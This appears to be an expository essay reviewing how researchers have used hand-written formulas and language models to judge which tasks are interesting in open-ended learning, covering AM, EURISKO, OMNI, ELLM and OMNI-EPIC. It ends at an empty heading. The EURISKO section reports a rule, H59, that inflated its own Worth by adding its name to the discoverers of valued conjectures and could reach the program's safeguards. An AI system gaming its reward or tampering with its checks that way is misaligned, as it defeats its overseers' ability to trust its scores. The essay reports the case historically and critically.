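# Language Models as Judges of What Is Interesting

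## The problem of choosing what is worth trying

An open-ended process keeps producing new and worthwhile things without a fixed goal, as biological evolution and human culture do. Computer scientists have tried for decades to build open-ended software, which must set its own tasks. An agent in a simulated world, for example, picks which skill to practise next, and a mathematics program picks which conjecture to examine. There are always far more options than anyone can try, and nobody has a formula for picking the worthwhile ones. Since 2023, a number of researchers have asked large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of mostly human-written text, to make this judgment. They theorize that such a model learns human taste along with human grammar. The rival suspicion is that it rates highly whatever resembles the text it learned from.

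A household robot that chooses its own exercises shows why taste matters. Some tasks are still too hard for it, and it has already mastered others. Software can filter out both kinds fairly well by tracking learning progress, which is how fast the robot's success rate on a task is changing. The rate doesn't change on tasks the robot always fails or always completes. But as Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) point out in *OMNI*, a robot that follows learning progress could spend forever rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. There are endless configurations and the robot can learn each one, so tracking learning progress never rules them out.

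Zhang and colleagues use "interesting" to mean, roughly, worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel. They say these words are hard to define, and quote Justice Potter Stewart's "I know it when I see it". Earlier researchers could not rely on that kind of judgment because their programs needed a number, so they wrote formulas to measure interest.

### Interest written by hand

The best-known early attempt is AM, a program Lenat (1976) built to explore elementary mathematics with no theorem to prove. AM started with 115 simple concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb. Each concept had a couple of dozen slots, mostly blank, for things like its definition and examples. All AM did was choose a slot and try to fill it. This work produced new concepts, which added more blank slots. AM kept an agenda of possible next steps, sometimes thousands of them, and each step had reasons with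 numerical values. A formula combined those values into a priority, and AM took the step that ranked highest.

*On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000) compares AM with four later programs and paraphrases some of AM's rules. A concept becomes more interesting if AM has derived it in more than one way, and less interesting if several attempts to find examples turn up few. A combination of two operations becomes more interesting if it has a property that neither operation has alone. With rules like these, AM got from sets to natural numbers, multiplication and primes, and it conjectured that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in exactly one way.

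AM then stalled. Lenat's explanation was that its new concepts had drifted too far from its rules. AM could not write good rules of its own, so it ended up applying rules meant for objects in general to numbers. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) traced part of the problem to the rule that had taken AM from sets to numbers. That rule could not take its own output as input, so AM used it only once.

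Lenat admitted that AM's interest scores were often far from a task's value in hindsight, though he thought a human researcher could not judge much better. He and AM both rated numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way as a promising idea, but it led nowhere. When he gave every concept the same starting worth, AM did noticeably worse but did not fail completely.

Some of AM's direction came from Lenat himself. A user could interrupt the program and name a concept, which marked it as interesting. Colton and colleagues count 43 rules for judging a concept's interest, of which 33 only pass on interest from somewhere else. If the user liked division, AM's theory grew around division. So AM is weak evidence that anyone had written rules that capture what is interesting. It shows only that rules can spread a person's interest from one concept to others.

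In their survey, Colton and colleagues reduce the five programs' ways of judging what is interesting to six measures. For each measure, the table gives an example of how a program computed it. HR is Colton's own program, and Graffiti, written by Siemion Fajtlowicz, proposes inequalities about graphs (networks of points and lines).

| Measure | What a program computed |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | Whether a conjecture holds for every stored example (Graffiti) |
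| Novelty | How rarely earlier concepts have sorted the examples into the same classes (HR) |
| Surprisingness | For a claim that two definitions are equivalent, the share of underlying concepts that only one of them uses (HR) |
| Applicability | The share of stored examples that fit a concept (AM and others) |
| Comprehensibility | How few earlier concepts went into building this one (HR) |
| Utility | How close a concept comes to a target that the user has set (HR) |

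All six measures are sensible, but none settles much without a person to interpret it. One program might rate the concept of an even prime as dull because it can find only one example, while another might rate it as interesting for the same reason, since it can now conjecture that 2 is the only one. A program also has to score a concept when it first appears, though the concept's real worth may not be clear until much later. Colton and colleagues suggest that Fermat's last theorem could have ended up in the appendix of a textbook had it not been so hard to prove.

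Hand-written formulas for interest have worked better than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they say that they "consistently fall short". By 2000, more than 60 papers in graph theory had investigated Graffiti's conjectures, and HR had found 14 interesting number sequences that the standard encyclopedia lacked. But Graffiti worked in a narrow domain, on material that Fajtlowicz supplied and mathematicians already cared about, and he also pruned its output by hand. The approach is hard to extend to other domains. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) note in *A Matter of Interest* that these systems often needed hundreds of rules, which limited how far they could scale. Some researchers have automated the writing of the formulas. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) use an evolutionary algorithm to produce interest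 measures for mathematical objects.

### Rewards for novelty and for surprise

A different tradition dropped the long lists of rules and looked for one simple quantity. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who later became co-authors of *OMNI*, proposed novelty search. The program ignores the goal and rewards a behaviour for being unlike earlier ones, which it keeps in an archive. The usual score is the average distance from a behaviour to its k nearest neighbours among those already seen:

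novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

There is a good argument for rewarding novelty. In a maze where the straight line towards the exit runs into a dead end, a robot rewarded for closeness to the exit will stay in the dead end, while one rewarded for going somewhere new will eventually leave it. The weakness is in how novelty is measured. Somebody has to decide which features of a behaviour count towards its distance from earlier ones, and if the position of every fork counts, a robot earns a reward for each new arrangement of the silverware. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection more generally, that an agent can exploit a novelty measure by producing many trivial solutions that differ only superficially.

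Curiosity rewards have a related defect. Here the agent carries a model that predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of the error:

reward = (predicted observation − actual observation)²

Methods that reward an agent for prediction error assume that a large error marks something the agent does not yet understand. But if the agent is in front of a television showing static, the error stays large forever, because nobody can predict static, and the agent has no reason to leave. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Curricula that choose tasks by regret, the gap between the best result an agent could get and its average result, can similarly favour highly random tasks over tasks the agent could learn.

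Rewarding learning progress usually keeps an agent from getting stuck watching television static, because the agent never gets better at predicting it. It doesn't keep the agent from pointless tasks at which it does improve, such as rearranging silverware.

These failures are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A quantity can track how interesting things are reasonably well until a search process optimizes hard for it. The search then finds cases that score high but aren't interesting, because those cases are often easier to reach.

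*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes AM's successor, a program that could invent and revise its own rules, each with a numerical Worth. One of the first rules it produced, H59, quickly reached nearly the highest Worth possible. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not work out what made it so good. They then found that whenever the program made a conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Ordinary safeguards did not work because the rules had access to the program's code, including the safeguards. Lenat eventually made a small part of the code impossible for any rule to change. He also reviewed the program's output after every 12 hours or so of machine time, deleting the rules he thought bad and rewarding the ones he liked.

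### Taste learned from text

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues proposed that researchers stop writing formulas for what is interesting. People often write about what interests and bores them, so a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing may already be able to tell the two apart. *OMNI* uses a language model to screen out dull tasks for a learning agent.

The argument rests on how these models learn. In pretraining, the first stage, engineers train a model to predict the next word across a vast body of text, adjusting it slightly after each error. A model can more easily predict how a film review will continue, or what a referee will object to in a manuscript, if it has learned which things reviewers call fresh and which they call tedious. The text already contains the reviewers' judgments, so nobody needs to label it separately.

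In post-training, engineers adjust the pretrained model on examples of good answers, and then towards answers that people prefer, or that a separate reward model predicts people will prefer. This makes it practical to ask a model for a rating out of ten. Zhang and colleagues' argument is about the written record, but a rating from a post-trained model also reflects the preferences of the people who compared the answers, and they were mostly judging how helpful replies were, not which experiment to run next.

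The hopeful view, which can be called the taste reading, is that the model has picked up human taste from what people have written. One reason to accept it is that written judgments of interest cover nearly every subject, so one model could serve both in a kitchen and in number theory, whereas AM needed new rules for each. Another is that these judgments depend on context. The first silverware arrangement may be worth learning while the four-hundredth may not be, and a reader of ordinary prose can tell this without a distance function.

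On a less flattering reading, a language model's judgments of what is interesting reflect what is familiar. A pretrained model learns what is probable in text, and people write more about fashionable topics than neglected ones. An idea expressed in a field's usual language resembles the good ideas in that field, whether or not it is good. An idea may also be missing from the written record because it was too dull to mention or because nobody had thought of it yet. An open-ended system needs to tell these cases apart, and it is hard to see how frequency in text could do that. The mathematician John Conway said a good conjecture should be outrageous, and a judge that prefers plausible-sounding ideas would rate such a conjecture lower.

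Following human taste would have hurt EURISKO, a program that Lenat entered in a 1981 tournament for a naval wargame with an immense number of legal fleets. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns, which the game designers' computer analysis also recommended. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. Experienced players jeered at it, but it won. Lenat attributed the win partly to the program's lack of common sense, which left it with few preconceptions about good fleets. He also admitted that it had found loopholes in the rules rather than any real naval insight, so a judge with conventional taste would have rejected a fleet that both exploited the rules and won.

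The two readings overlap, since people are also biased toward the familiar and the fashionable. Goodhart's law applies under both, because a search that optimizes hard for a model's ratings can find cases where the ratings are wrong. But the readings make different predictions, and three tests could distinguish them.

The easiest way to test whether a language model has taste is to compare its ratings with people's. Researchers give both the same items, as Mishra and colleagues did with competition mathematics problems. People disagree with each other, so the model should be judged against the human agreement ceiling, which is how well one half of a group predicts the other half's ratings. Poor agreement would be strong evidence that the model lacks taste. Good agreement is weaker evidence that it has taste, because a judge that favours the familiar will also agree with people on ordinary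 items, and most such studies use ordinary items.

Another test is to check whether ratings depend on familiarity when quality stays the same. For instance, one could describe the same idea in common and uncommon terms, or compare equally good items that the model has seen often and rarely. If the score rises with exposure, the judge has a familiarity bias. Comparing the model with people also matters, because a model whose scores rise no faster with exposure than theirs has arguably learned human taste, including its faults.

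The third measure is how the chosen items turn out. Researchers train the agent on the selected tasks, or run the selected experiments, and see whether they lead to anything. Of the three measures, this is the closest to what an open-ended system needs, but it is slow and expensive. Citations and prizes partly measure fashion, so a judge that favors fashionable ideas will score well on them. And if researchers follow up only the model's picks, they never learn how the rejected ideas would have turned out, so a proper test must also include some ideas that the model rated boring.

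## OMNI: a language model filters tasks for a learning agent

Most of OMNI works without a language model, by tracking an agent's learning progress on each task in a pool. A language model then labels some tasks as boring, and OMNI divides their sampling weights by a thousand, so the agent almost never tries them.

The agent learns by reinforcement learning, acting in a simulated world by trial and error and receiving a reward when it completes the current task. Before each attempt, the program draws a task from the pool. The simplest method is to give every task an equal chance, but in a large pool this wastes most of the training on tasks that are too easy or too hard.

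### Finding the tasks an agent can learn now

Zhang and colleagues adapted this half of OMNI from *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), in which Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent to fetch items on command in Minecraft. They tracked changes in the agent's success rate instead of having it practise whatever it managed about half the time, because a middling success rate doesn't always mean there is more to learn. For example, an agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens in 20% of attempts, its success rate will never pass 20%, even after it has learned the task perfectly.

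Success rates are noisy, which makes change hard to measure. Two readings close together differ mostly by chance, and two readings far apart miss a recent improvement. Kanitscheider and colleagues got round this with two running averages, which the program updates as results come in:

fast = a × (latest success rate) + (1 − a) × (previous fast)

slow = a × fast + (1 − a) × (previous slow)

Here a is a small fraction that sets how quickly the averages move. The fast average lags a little behind the agent's real success rate, and the slow average lags behind the fast one. While the agent improves, the fast average stays above the slow one. Once the agent stops improving, the slow average catches up.

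Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted the agent to learn many tasks passably, and cared much more about a new task going from almost nothing to 5% than about an old one going from 95% to 99.99%. So before comparing the two averages, the program puts each through a reweighting formula:

f(p) = (1 − θ)p / (p + θ(1 − 2p)), with θ = 0.1

The formula leaves 0 and 1 where they are and moves 0.1 all the way up to 0.5, which stretches the bottom of the scale and squeezes the top. A gap between 10% and 20% comes out as 0.19, while a gap between 60% and 70% comes out as 0.02. Learning progress is then the size of the difference:

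learning progress = |f(fast) − f(slow)|

Because of the absolute value, a falling success rate counts as much as a rising one, so Kanitscheider and colleagues call this version bidirectional. When they counted only gains, the agent went through cycles of forgetting. For example, as it got better at collecting saplings, the program sent it to the surface more often, where it also got better at other surface items and was then given more practice on those. Meanwhile it almost completely forgot how to obtain the underground items. The bidirectional version puts a task back into practice as soon as the agent starts to get worse at it. The two versions reached similar peaks (82 and 79 of the 107 items), but the agent kept what it had learned only with the bidirectional one. Each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, so these figures come from one run per method.

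Zhang and colleagues added a correction for luck. An agent that presses buttons at random will complete some tasks fairly often, and OMNI measures success from that baseline:

adjusted rate = (success rate − random agent's rate) / (1 − random agent's rate)

Suppose a random agent completes a task 40% of the time, and the fast and slow averages are 50% and 40%. Without the correction, the reweighting formula treats the task as half learned, and learning progress is only about 0.04. With the correction, the averages become 17% and 0%, and learning progress is about 0.64, which reflects the fact that the agent has just begun to learn the task.

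The program converts learning progress into a probability of selecting each task. It standardises the scores across the pool and passes them through an S-shaped curve that gives most tasks very little weight. The curve flattens at the top, so one or two tasks with very high scores don't dominate the training. Kanitscheider and colleagues designed it to put about 90% of the weight on roughly a fifth of the tasks.

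### The language model's veto

The other half of OMNI is the model of interestingness, a foundation model that predicts which tasks people would find interesting. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, usually text, and used for many purposes. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models. The prompt describes the simulated world and its objects, and includes a statement that the agent wants to "learn as many interestingly different skills as possible". It also lists the tasks the agent already does well and the tasks the model has to judge, and gives a few worked examples of the expected answer.

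The program uses the answers to sort the pool into an interesting set and a boring set. Interesting tasks keep the weight that learning progress gave them, and the program multiplies the weight of boring ones by 0.001. It then rescales all the weights so they add up to 1.

If three tasks have learning progress weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the language model labels the first two boring, their weights drop to 0.0005 and 0.0003 while the third stays at 0.2. The third task's share of the draws rises from 20% to 0.2 / 0.2008, or about 99.6%. The agent was learning the first two faster, but that now has little effect, because a boring task needs a thousand times the learning progress weight of an interesting one to be drawn as often.

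The language model does not filter tasks by difficulty. If it approves a task that is far too hard, learning progress stays near zero, so the agent rarely gets the task. The prompt lists what the agent does well, so the model may judge a task interesting early in training but boring once the agent has learned something similar.

The code that Zhang and colleagues released for one of their simulated worlds reads GPT-3's judgments from saved files, so rerunning it repeats the training without querying GPT-3 again.

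### What the agents learned

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three simulated worlds. Crafter is a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft, BabyAI is a grid world in which an agent follows short written instructions, and AI2-THOR simulates the rooms of a house in three dimensions. In each world, they compared OMNI with uniform sampling, which gives every task an equal chance of being chosen, and with sampling based on learning progress alone.

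| World | Tasks learned with uniform sampling | With learning progress alone | With OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The Crafter pool held 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 impossible ones. The boring tasks in this first experiment were repeats of the interesting ones. With uniform sampling, about nine draws in ten went to an impossible task and only one in 75 went to an interesting one, so it isn't surprising that the agent learned just four. Sampling by learning progress removes the impossible tasks, since the agent never improves at them, but six out of seven of the remaining tasks are boring.

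With OMNI, the agent learned 82 tasks, but the pool had only 15 interesting ones, so at least 67 must have been tasks that OMNI was steering it away from. Presumably these took little extra practice, because an agent that can reliably find and collect something can easily learn to do it again. Time spent on a new skill therefore also helps with all of its repeats. By contrast, an agent guided by learning progress alone can spend long stretches on repeats of what it knows and reach the next skill late.

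This makes the Crafter result good evidence that OMNI trains an agent efficiently. The score counts every task equally, including the boring ones, and OMNI still scored highest. But for the same reason, the score has little to do with interest. It measures how much of the task pool the agent mastered, and Zhang and colleagues chose the tasks in it.

The AI2-THOR experiment had no fixed pool of tasks. A language model kept proposing new tasks and writing the code that checked whether the agent had completed them, a method that OMNI-EPIC later extended to whole environments. The two baselines drew their tasks at random. OMNI has its largest relative lead here, but the comparison is also the hardest to interpret, because OMNI's agent had a different source of tasks as well as a different filter. Random household tasks may be senseless or far too hard, so the gap between 2 and 13 could come mostly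 from the language model's ability to propose sensible tasks, with its judgment of what is interesting adding little.

### Detecting repeats

OMNI's prompts come close to explaining why a task is not worth learning, which a language model that has absorbed human taste should not need. The prompts' worked examples, given in the appendices, mark repeats and recombinations of known tasks as boring. Zhang and colleagues built the boring tasks for their Crafter experiments out of repeats, compounds (tasks made by joining others together) and synonyms (the same task in different words). For the first two kinds, the prompts had already given GPT-3 examples of the rule, so it only needed to continue a pattern. That takes some understanding of language but doesn't require an opinion about what is worth doing.

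As a control, described in an appendix, Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model's verdicts with sentence embeddings, which turn sentences into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. This measures distance, much as novelty search does, and involves no judgment of what is interesting. On repeats it did as well as OMNI. So a measure of sentence similarity would have been enough for the main Crafter experiment, with its 82 tasks against 55.

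The embeddings did worse than OMNI on compound tasks, which join two known skills. Such a task can look quite different from either skill alone, and the language model was better at recognizing that it contained nothing new. This is the paper's best evidence that a language model adds something to a distance measure, though it would be stronger if the worked examples had not already marked recombinations as boring.

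With synonyms, the language model misjudged the agent under the first prompt, and Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompt. That was reasonable, but they could tell the verdicts were wrong because they had decided beforehand which tasks were boring, and a system choosing among research ideas has no such list to check against.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an oracle model of interestingness, which follows their own division of the tasks. It shows how well the agent could do if the filter never made a mistake, so it is a sensible way to measure how much GPT-3's errors hurt the agent's performance. But their division was the standard of correctness throughout, and no other people rated the tasks. A model that matched the oracle perfectly would have recovered their rule, which other people may or may not share, though most would probably agree that collecting the same thing over and over is dull.

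The more serious gap is that the pool contains no task that is new, learnable and pointless. Zhang and colleagues' boring tasks all fail the novelty half of their definition, not the worthwhile half. Each is dull because of its relation to another task that the agent can do or could do. Crafter could easily supply new but pointless tasks, such as learning to stand exactly three steps from a cow or to visit every patch of sand in order of size. Neither repeats another task, and a person would see no reason to do either. A model that rejected them without a similar case in its prompt would show something closer to taste.

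The experiments show that a language model can detect redundant tasks, and that removing them speeds up learning. This is useful because the silverware problem is a problem of redundancy, and a short prompt in plain English is much easier to write than a new distance measure for each domain. But a position paper, *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), goes beyond this evidence when it cites OMNI for the statement that foundation models "capture human notions of interestingness", which it attributes to their training on human data. That explanation may be right, but OMNI's experiments hardly test it.

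### ELLM: rewarding the goals a model suggests

A slightly earlier system says more about the worthwhile half. Four months before OMNI, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, introduced ELLM, short for Exploring with LLMs. OMNI's language model filters a list of tasks in Crafter, whereas ELLM's comes up with the goals. At each step, the program describes in words what the agent can see, what it is carrying and which verbs it can use, and asks the model what to do. The model might suggest chopping a tree or attacking a skeleton. The program then compares a description of what the agent did with each suggestion:

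reward = similarity(description of what happened, suggested goal), if above a threshold, and otherwise 0

The similarity comes from sentence embeddings, and when there are several suggestions, the agent gets the reward for the closest match. The agent doesn't need to be given the suggestions.

Du and colleagues made Crafter harder by changing its actions. The original game has a single "do" action, which means attack in front of a zombie and eat in front of a plant. They replaced it with 260 combinations of verbs and nouns, most of them absurd, such as drinking a tree. This gave the agent many new things to do that were not worth doing, the kind of task missing from OMNI's pool.

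ELLM's agent averaged about 6 of the game's achievements per episode over training. Three methods that reward novelty all averaged fewer than 3, including one that could pursue any goal expressible in the game's vocabulary, even nonsensical ones such as drinking a tree. An agent given a perfect list of sensible goals and exact rewards reached 9. The language model's common sense therefore closed about half the gap between rewarding novelty alone and perfect guidance.

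Du and colleagues report that six of the ten sensible actions for which the agent received rewards had appeared in the prompt's two worked examples. When they tried a prompt with a single example containing two goals, along with more detailed instructions, the share of good suggestions fell from 65% to 34%, but the agent did about as well in training. This means that the agent was not just copying the examples. However, the new instructions told the model to use its knowledge of Minecraft. People have written an enormous amount about Minecraft, and Crafter is a copy of it, so a model that favours the familiar would do well in Crafter for that reason alone.

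ELLM avoids repetition with a fixed rule that drops any suggestion the agent has already achieved in the current episode, and Du and colleagues found this step essential. ELLM's language model judges only whether a suggestion is sensible. In OMNI's Crafter experiments, the authors had already decided which tasks in the list were sensible, and the model only spotted repetition. So neither system tests whether a language model can judge both parts of interestingness.

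A second experiment came closer to comparing the model with people. It used Housekeep, a simulated house where the agent has to put misplaced objects where they belong. The correct places come from a survey of ordinary people. The model rejected wrong places at least 87% of the time in all four test rooms, but it was much less reliable at accepting right ones, with accuracy between 50% and 88%. Some of its errors were arguable, such as putting a vase on the living room table, and Du and colleagues suspect that people disagree about these too. Without a figure for how often people disagree, it is hard to know how much of the error is the model's.

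A filter can also be wrong about something important. ELLM's language model never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which an agent in Crafter needs to mine stone, so the agent got no reward for the step that opens up the later part of the game. Du and colleagues note that such errors can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill, and suggest adding a conventional novelty reward as a backstop. With OMNI's factor of 0.001, the agent could still get a task wrongly judged boring, but only rarely while interesting tasks remained.

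### Optimising against the judge

In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) accept that OMNI works in practice. They object that its method amounts to asking what a person would want to learn next, and a lesson that helps a person may not help an artificial learner with a different architecture and different knowledge. They add that language models have no special insight into what they are about to learn. They also doubt that a language model can tell a promising direction from a dead end in subjects that people have not yet explored.

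OMNI is partly protected from this because its learning progress half measures the actual agent. The objection still applies to the language model's veto. In the version of Crafter that Du and colleagues started from, a crafting table takes two pieces of wood. A person would find collecting the second piece boring and repetitive, but the agent needs it to build the table. The agent could still learn to collect it while trying to build the table, if building the table is in the task pool and not too hard to learn in one go. If it is too hard, the agent may need the boring task as an intermediate step.

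Zhang and colleagues also worry that Goodhart's law applies to a language model's judgment. Their Crafter and BabyAI experiments were very unlikely to run into this problem because the tasks came from a fixed list, so the system could not discover new ones that the model might wrongly judge interesting. The risk begins when the system can invent its own tasks, as in AI2-THOR, and grows with the number it invents.

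Zhang and colleagues suggest human feedback as a remedy, but they did not test it. People would judge what the open-ended process turns up, and their judgments would correct the model of interestingness, much as human preferences shape a chatbot in post-training. Lenat's regular reviews of EURISKO's rules were manageable for one man and one program, but a process that never stops would need human raters indefinitely. The raters would also need to see some of the tasks that the model had rejected. Otherwise they could correct its bad picks but would never find tasks it was wrong to reject, such as the wood pickaxe.

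## OMNI-EPIC: a language model invents the tasks and judges them

In OMNI's main experiments, the language model could only accept or reject tasks from a list that Zhang and colleagues had written. Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, who both worked on OMNI, then helped build *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has no such list. One language model invents each task and programs a simulated world for it, and a second model decides whether the task is interesting enough to train a robot on. EPIC stands for Environments Programmed in Code.

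Writing tasks as code lets an agent encounter a wider range of environments. Earlier systems varied a few settings, such as the size of the obstacles on a course, so their agents only saw obstacle courses. A programming language can in principle describe any environment that a computer can simulate, and Clune calls a system that could produce all of them Darwin Complete. OMNI-EPIC is not Darwin Complete because its programs all run in one physics simulator, PyBullet. Even so, they can describe countless tasks that are learnable but pointless. Faldor and colleagues give the example of kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions, another case of the silverware problem.

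### One cycle of the system

Faldor and colleagues wrote three tasks to start the archive: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal. In each cycle, the program picks a random task from the archive. It then compares embeddings of the tasks' descriptions and code to find the five most similar tasks that the robot has learned and the five most similar that it has failed. The program gives these examples to Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, and asks for a new task that is learnable and interesting. The model describes the task in words.

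The same model turns the description into a Python program. The program builds the world, moves its parts, calculates the robot's reward and decides when to end the attempt, for example if the robot falls off a platform. If the program crashes, the model gets the error message and tries to fix the code, up to five times.

The program also has a separate function that checks whether the robot has succeeded. For a task like "run forward", the reward might depend on the robot's speed at every moment, which helps it learn, while the success check only tests whether the robot got past a certain point. The robot never trains on the success check, so it has less opportunity to exploit it.

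GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then makes a second judgment of whether the new task is interesting, comparing it with the ten most similar tasks in the archive. If the answer is no, the system discards the task. Faldor and colleagues liken this second check to a researcher who gets an idea from a handful of papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new. It can help because the first model saw only part of the archive, and because language models are often better at evaluating a solution than producing one.

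If the answer is yes, the robot trains for two million time steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. The robot is a simulated R2D2 that can move forward or backward, turn left or right, jump or do nothing. Training starts from the policy (the learned rule for choosing actions) for the most similar task in the archive that the robot has already learned. Each task gets its own specialist policy, so no single agent learns them all.

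When training ends, the success check runs. If the robot fails, a language model revises the environment, perhaps by changing the reward or simplifying the world, and the robot trains again. In these experiments, each task got one revision. The archive then stores the task as learned or failed.

In OMNI, a formula measured learning progress and the language model judged only which tasks were interesting. OMNI-EPIC has no such formula, so the language model reads examples of tasks the robot has learned and tasks it has failed, and estimates what the robot could learn next. Faldor and colleagues leave the use of measured learning progress to choose environments for future work.

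### From one bridge to the next

The bridge tasks show most clearly how the system uses its archive. In the starting task, a bridge with two-metre gaps connected two platforms 50 metres apart. The system's first new task had a shorter bridge with no gaps, but its five segments moved up and down by a metre every two seconds. The robot learned to cross both. Task 4 combined them in a bridge of six moving segments with one-metre gaps. The robot learned to cross this one too, starting from the policy for the first moving bridge.

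OMNI's prompts taught GPT-3 to reject combinations of known tasks as boring, whereas Faldor and colleagues present this combination as a good next step. The two positions are compatible, because OMNI's boring combinations joined one known task to another, while jumping between moving segments takes timing that neither earlier bridge required. In each system, the researchers' prompt influences where the model draws the line between the two kinds of combination.

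Failures also influence later proposals. The robot could not learn to push a box to a target on a moving platform (task 9), and later platform tasks left out the pushing. After the robot failed an obstacle course (task 12), the system produced one with fewer obstacles.

To test whether old skills help with new tasks, Faldor and colleagues trained the robot on 25 generated tasks, once with inherited policies and once from scratch, and repeated this five times. The median success rate was 63.2% with inherited policies and 36.8% from scratch. The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap (42.1% to 69.5% and 31.6% to 53.7%).

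### A long run without a robot

Because training takes most of the time, Faldor and colleagues also ran OMNI-EPIC for 200 iterations without training, treating every task as learned. From three starting tasks, it generated deliveries, dodgeball, table service in a busy restaurant and ball games against moving goalkeepers. Many of the later tasks contained moving objects, though none of the starting ones did.

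No robot attempted the tasks in this run, so nothing corrected the language model when it proposed impossible ones. The prompt for proposing tasks states that the robot can push things but cannot grab, carry or stack them, and it rules out tasks that need those skills. Yet the examples that Faldor and colleagues chose to show from this run include stacking dishes and retrieving a ball that is too heavy to push all the way. In a normal run the robot would have failed these tasks, and the failures would have shaped later proposals. Here the tasks entered the archive as successes, and new tasks could build on them.

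One of these tasks, a construction site cleanup, shows how much a task's description can differ from its code. In the description, the robot sorts bricks, metal and planks into bins while a bulldozer pushes dirt and an excavator swings its arm. In the code, the bulldozer is a sliding box, the excavator is a sphere that travels in a circle and the bins are solid blocks. The program counts a piece of debris as picked up once the robot touches it, and as binned once it touches the right block. So the robot has to push 15 grey boxes against three blocks while avoiding two moving objects.

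That might still be a good exercise, but setting it on a construction site makes it sound more novel than it is. GPT-4o sees the description and the code together, so the theme could affect its verdict. Faldor and colleagues did not test how its answers change when the story changes but the physics doesn't.

### Short runs with training

Faldor and colleagues also did five short runs with training, all from the same three starting tasks. In the run they show in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected 1 as uninteresting. They then changed parts of the system one at a time and counted how many tasks the robot learned:

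| Version of the system | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full system, the run shown in detail | 16 |
| Examples drawn at random from the archive, not by similarity | 5 |
| No failed tasks among the examples | 7 |
| Prompt without any request for learnable tasks | 0 |

Each figure seems to come from a single run, so the gap between 5 and 7 means little. Without failed examples, the language model proposed tasks similar to ones the robot had already failed. The zero is the most relevant result here because that prompt asked only for interesting tasks. Its request for rich environments with many objects presumably made the tasks harder, which may explain part of the failure. Still, even with examples of both learned and failed tasks, the language model proposed none that the robot went on to learn.

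GPT-4o did very little filtering in this run, rejecting one task while 22 reached training. Either Claude's proposals were almost all interesting or GPT-4o had a low bar. The prompt suggests that the bar was at least somewhat low, because it lists five ways for a task to count as interesting, including being new, fun to watch or not too easy for the robot, and a task needs to meet only one.

OMNI's definition required a task to be both new and worthwhile. Under OMNI-EPIC's prompt, standing exactly three steps from a cow would count as interesting because the archive has nothing like it. A repeat of an old task could also count if it was fun to watch.

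### Measuring variety and progress

Faldor and colleagues tested what the archive and the interest judgments contribute by comparing the full system with two reduced versions, one without the archive and one without the model of interestingness. The second version leaves the request for interesting tasks out of its prompt and skips GPT-4o's check. They call it "Learning Progress Only", though the learning progress here is the language model's guess about what the robot can learn.

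OMNI-EPIC measures variety by cell coverage. It converts each task's description and code into an embedding, reduces the embeddings to two dimensions and divides that space into a grid, with 50 divisions along each axis in the main analysis. The score is the number of grid cells that contain at least one task, so a system that keeps making the same task scores low.

Over three long runs of each version, the full system covered more cells than either reduced version, and Faldor and colleagues report the difference as significant (p < 0.05, Mann-Whitney U test). This test ranks the results from two groups together and calculates how often chance alone would separate them at least as much. Six results can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if every run of the full system beat every run of a reduced version, the exact p-value would be 0.05 for a one-sided test and 0.10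 for a two-sided test. Neither is below 0.05, so the reported value must come from an approximation or from more than three data points per version.

The difference also appeared on coarser grids, so the full system probably writes more varied tasks. The trend was similar in the short runs with training but not always significant, which Faldor and colleagues attribute to the runs' length.

Coverage also can't show that the variety is interesting. It measures how much the tasks' text differs, much as novelty search measures distances between behaviours, so an absurd task fills a cell as well as a good one. Turning a pushing exercise into a construction site might also fill a new cell. The comparison doesn't show which interest judgment helped either, since the reduced version lacks both the request in the prompt and GPT-4o's check. If GPT-4o rejected as few tasks in other runs as in the one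 shown, most of the improvement probably came from the request.

Faldor and colleagues measure OMNI-EPIC's progress with ANNECS-OMNI, which extends ANNECS (Accumulated Number of Novel Environments Created and Solved), a measure Rui Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020. ANNECS counts environments that were neither too hard nor too easy for the agent when the system created them and that the system eventually solved. Despite its name, it doesn't measure novelty, so a system could raise its count by endlessly moving a goal a little to the left. ANNECS-OMNI also requires a foundation model to judge each task interesting compared with the tasks already solved.

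In five runs of each version with training, the full system scored significantly higher on ANNECS-OMNI than both reduced versions (p < 0.05), and its score kept rising until the runs ended. Faldor and colleagues call this "a new high watermark in our field's longstanding quest" for open-ended algorithms.

### A system scored by its own kind of judge

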